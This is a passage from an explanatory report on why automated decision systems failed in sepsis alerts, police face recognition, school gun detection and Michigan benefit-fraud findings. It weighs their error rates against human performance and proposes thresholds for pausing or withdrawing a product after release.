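| System | Share of flags that were right | Time to stop the harm | Why the mistake got through |
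|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model (original) | 12% | Hours | Too many alerts, and no alert for most cases |
| Face recognition in Detroit | About 4%, by the police chief's estimate | Months | The line-up repeated the software's test |
| Gun detection | Under 1% needed police | Minutes | The cancellation didn't reach the principal's attention |
| Benefit fraud, computer alone | About 15% | Weeks or months | Nobody checked before the agency acted |

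Low precision alone did not make these systems unacceptable. If checking a flagged patient takes ten minutes, finding one sepsis patient whose treatment is late takes a little over six hours of staff time, which could be well worth it if the patient lives as a result. The sepsis model's poor recall and repeated alerts are stronger reasons to reject it. A fraud finding that is right 15% of the time may also justify asking someone for their weekly payslips, but it cannot justify fining them. Michigan and Detroit treated leads as conclusions, and Baltimore County sent unverified leads to people who could call the police.

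More human review would not have fixed every case. In Baltimore County, the review was fast and correct, so making the cancellation impossible to miss would have helped more than adding another reviewer. In Detroit, the police needed a different kind of evidence, which extra time would not have supplied.

#### Whether these are just the failures

The four systems here were included because they failed, so they can't show how often AI products fail. Other systems have had better results. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that use of TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins, was followed by lower mortality in a study at several hospitals. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a detection system in another school district that identified six real firearms. That article appeared in a security trade magazine,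 and the result is hard to weigh without the number of false alarms.

Three of the four cases rest on more than anecdotes. The sepsis figures cover every eligible stay in the study, Michigan reviewed tens of thousands of cases, and the inspector general's figure of under 1% covers thousands of Baltimore County's alerts, not just the one at Kenwood. Face recognition is the exception, because wrongful arrests come to light one at a time. There is also no reliable national count of searches that led police to the right person, so nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest. The known arrests are still good evidence that a match followed by a line-up can go badly wrong.

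#### Whether people did any better

People made mistakes before these systems arrived, and they sometimes compare poorly with the systems. Michigan's investigators were involved in 22,589 cases, and the agency later reversed 44% of those findings. In the year to September 2016, after automatic fraud decisions had ended, judges still reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that reached them. Appealed decisions aren't a fair sample, because people are more likely to appeal a decision that looks wrong. Still, returning to human decisions would not have been enough to make the agency reliable.

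The computer started both groups of cases, and investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the 85% and 44% figures don't directly compare computers with people. The difference is large enough to suggest that review helped, but only an experiment that sent similar cases to each route could show how much.

The 183 sepsis patients who were treated late show that clinicians miss cases a model can find. Mistaken eyewitnesses also contributed to about two-thirds of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned, according to the Innocence Project. A police force that used face recognition matches only to decide whom to investigate could therefore make fewer wrongful arrests than it would without them. There seems to be no comparable figure for gun detection, because nobody was watching thousands of school cameras before the software was installed.

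Software can make mistakes faster than people do, even when it makes no more of them per case. MiDAS produced about 1,800 fraud findings a month without human involvement, all with the same flaws. An investigator who misunderstood quarterly wages would have harmed far fewer people before a colleague or a judge noticed the mistake.

### Signs to watch after release

A team should decide before release what will make it pause or withdraw a product, because a bad number is easier to explain away once customers depend on it. The triggers below are suggested starting points. "Pause" means people take over the decision, or the product goes back to making suggestions, while the team investigates.

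| Sign | Pause when | Withdraw when |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals upheld | More than 10 of 50 randomly chosen decisions are wrong, for a limit of 20% | 16 or more of the 50 are wrong |
| Reviewers who almost never disagree | They change fewer than half as many outputs as expected | Planted errors show that the residual error rate is over the limit, and better conditions don't fix it |
| Ignored alerts | Staff respond in time to fewer than half | Staff find no more real cases with the alerts than without them |
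| Complaints from one group | The group's rate of wrong flags is twice the average, or one person suffers serious, irreversible harm | The gap or the danger remains after a fix |
| Changes after an update | Flags or errors rise or fall by a quarter without a known cause | The new version fails the original release test and the team can't restore the old one |

The share of appeals upheld is a useful early warning, but most people in Michigan never appealed. If that share rises or is already above the limit, the team should check a random sample that includes uncontested decisions. With a limit of 20%, a system whose true error rate is 10% has less than a 1% chance of making the 16 mistakes that trigger the pause. A system exactly at the limit has about a 3% chance, and one as bad as MiDAS would fail almost immediately.

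When reviewers rarely change a system's outputs, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. If 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers are supposed to catch 80% of the mistakes, they should change about eight outputs in 100. If they change only two, the team can find out why with a seeded-error test, which adds known mistakes to the outputs and measures how many the reviewers catch. Until then, the team shouldn't count the review as a safeguard.

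When staff ignore alerts, they miss cases the system correctly flagged. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If staff responded to the same share of correct alerts, a model that catches 33% of cases would lead to action on only about 4% of them. Hospitals can pause alerts when there are too many, as the University of Michigan did in April 2020 after nurses reported too many sepsis alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The early weeks of COVID-19 had changed which patients were in the hospital, so a team should apply the last row of the table to sudden changes even if the software hasn't changed.

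When complaints come mainly from one group, the team has to compare error rates as well as inspect the design. Maryland's inspector general for education received complaints that Omnilert targeted students of colour, and concluded that it showed no bias because it detects objects and doesn't use race. That doesn't rule out bias, because such a detector can still raise more false alarms for students with darker skin, for example if a dark object is harder to make out against a dark hand. The district could count false alarms by group and by school, adjusting for how many students pass each camera. A lack of complaints isn't reassuring, since people may never learn that software was involved.

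The safest way to compare versions after an update is to run both on the same cases. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study did this by letting the original model keep scoring patients in the background after the new one took over the alerts. If an unexplained change appears and the old version is still safe to use, the team should restore it before looking for the cause.

A pause should also cover decisions the system has already made. Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but took until August 2017 to finish reviewing the old ones. An agency that pauses such a system should suspend fines and collections the same day, because stopping new findings does not help people who are already paying for a mistaken one.
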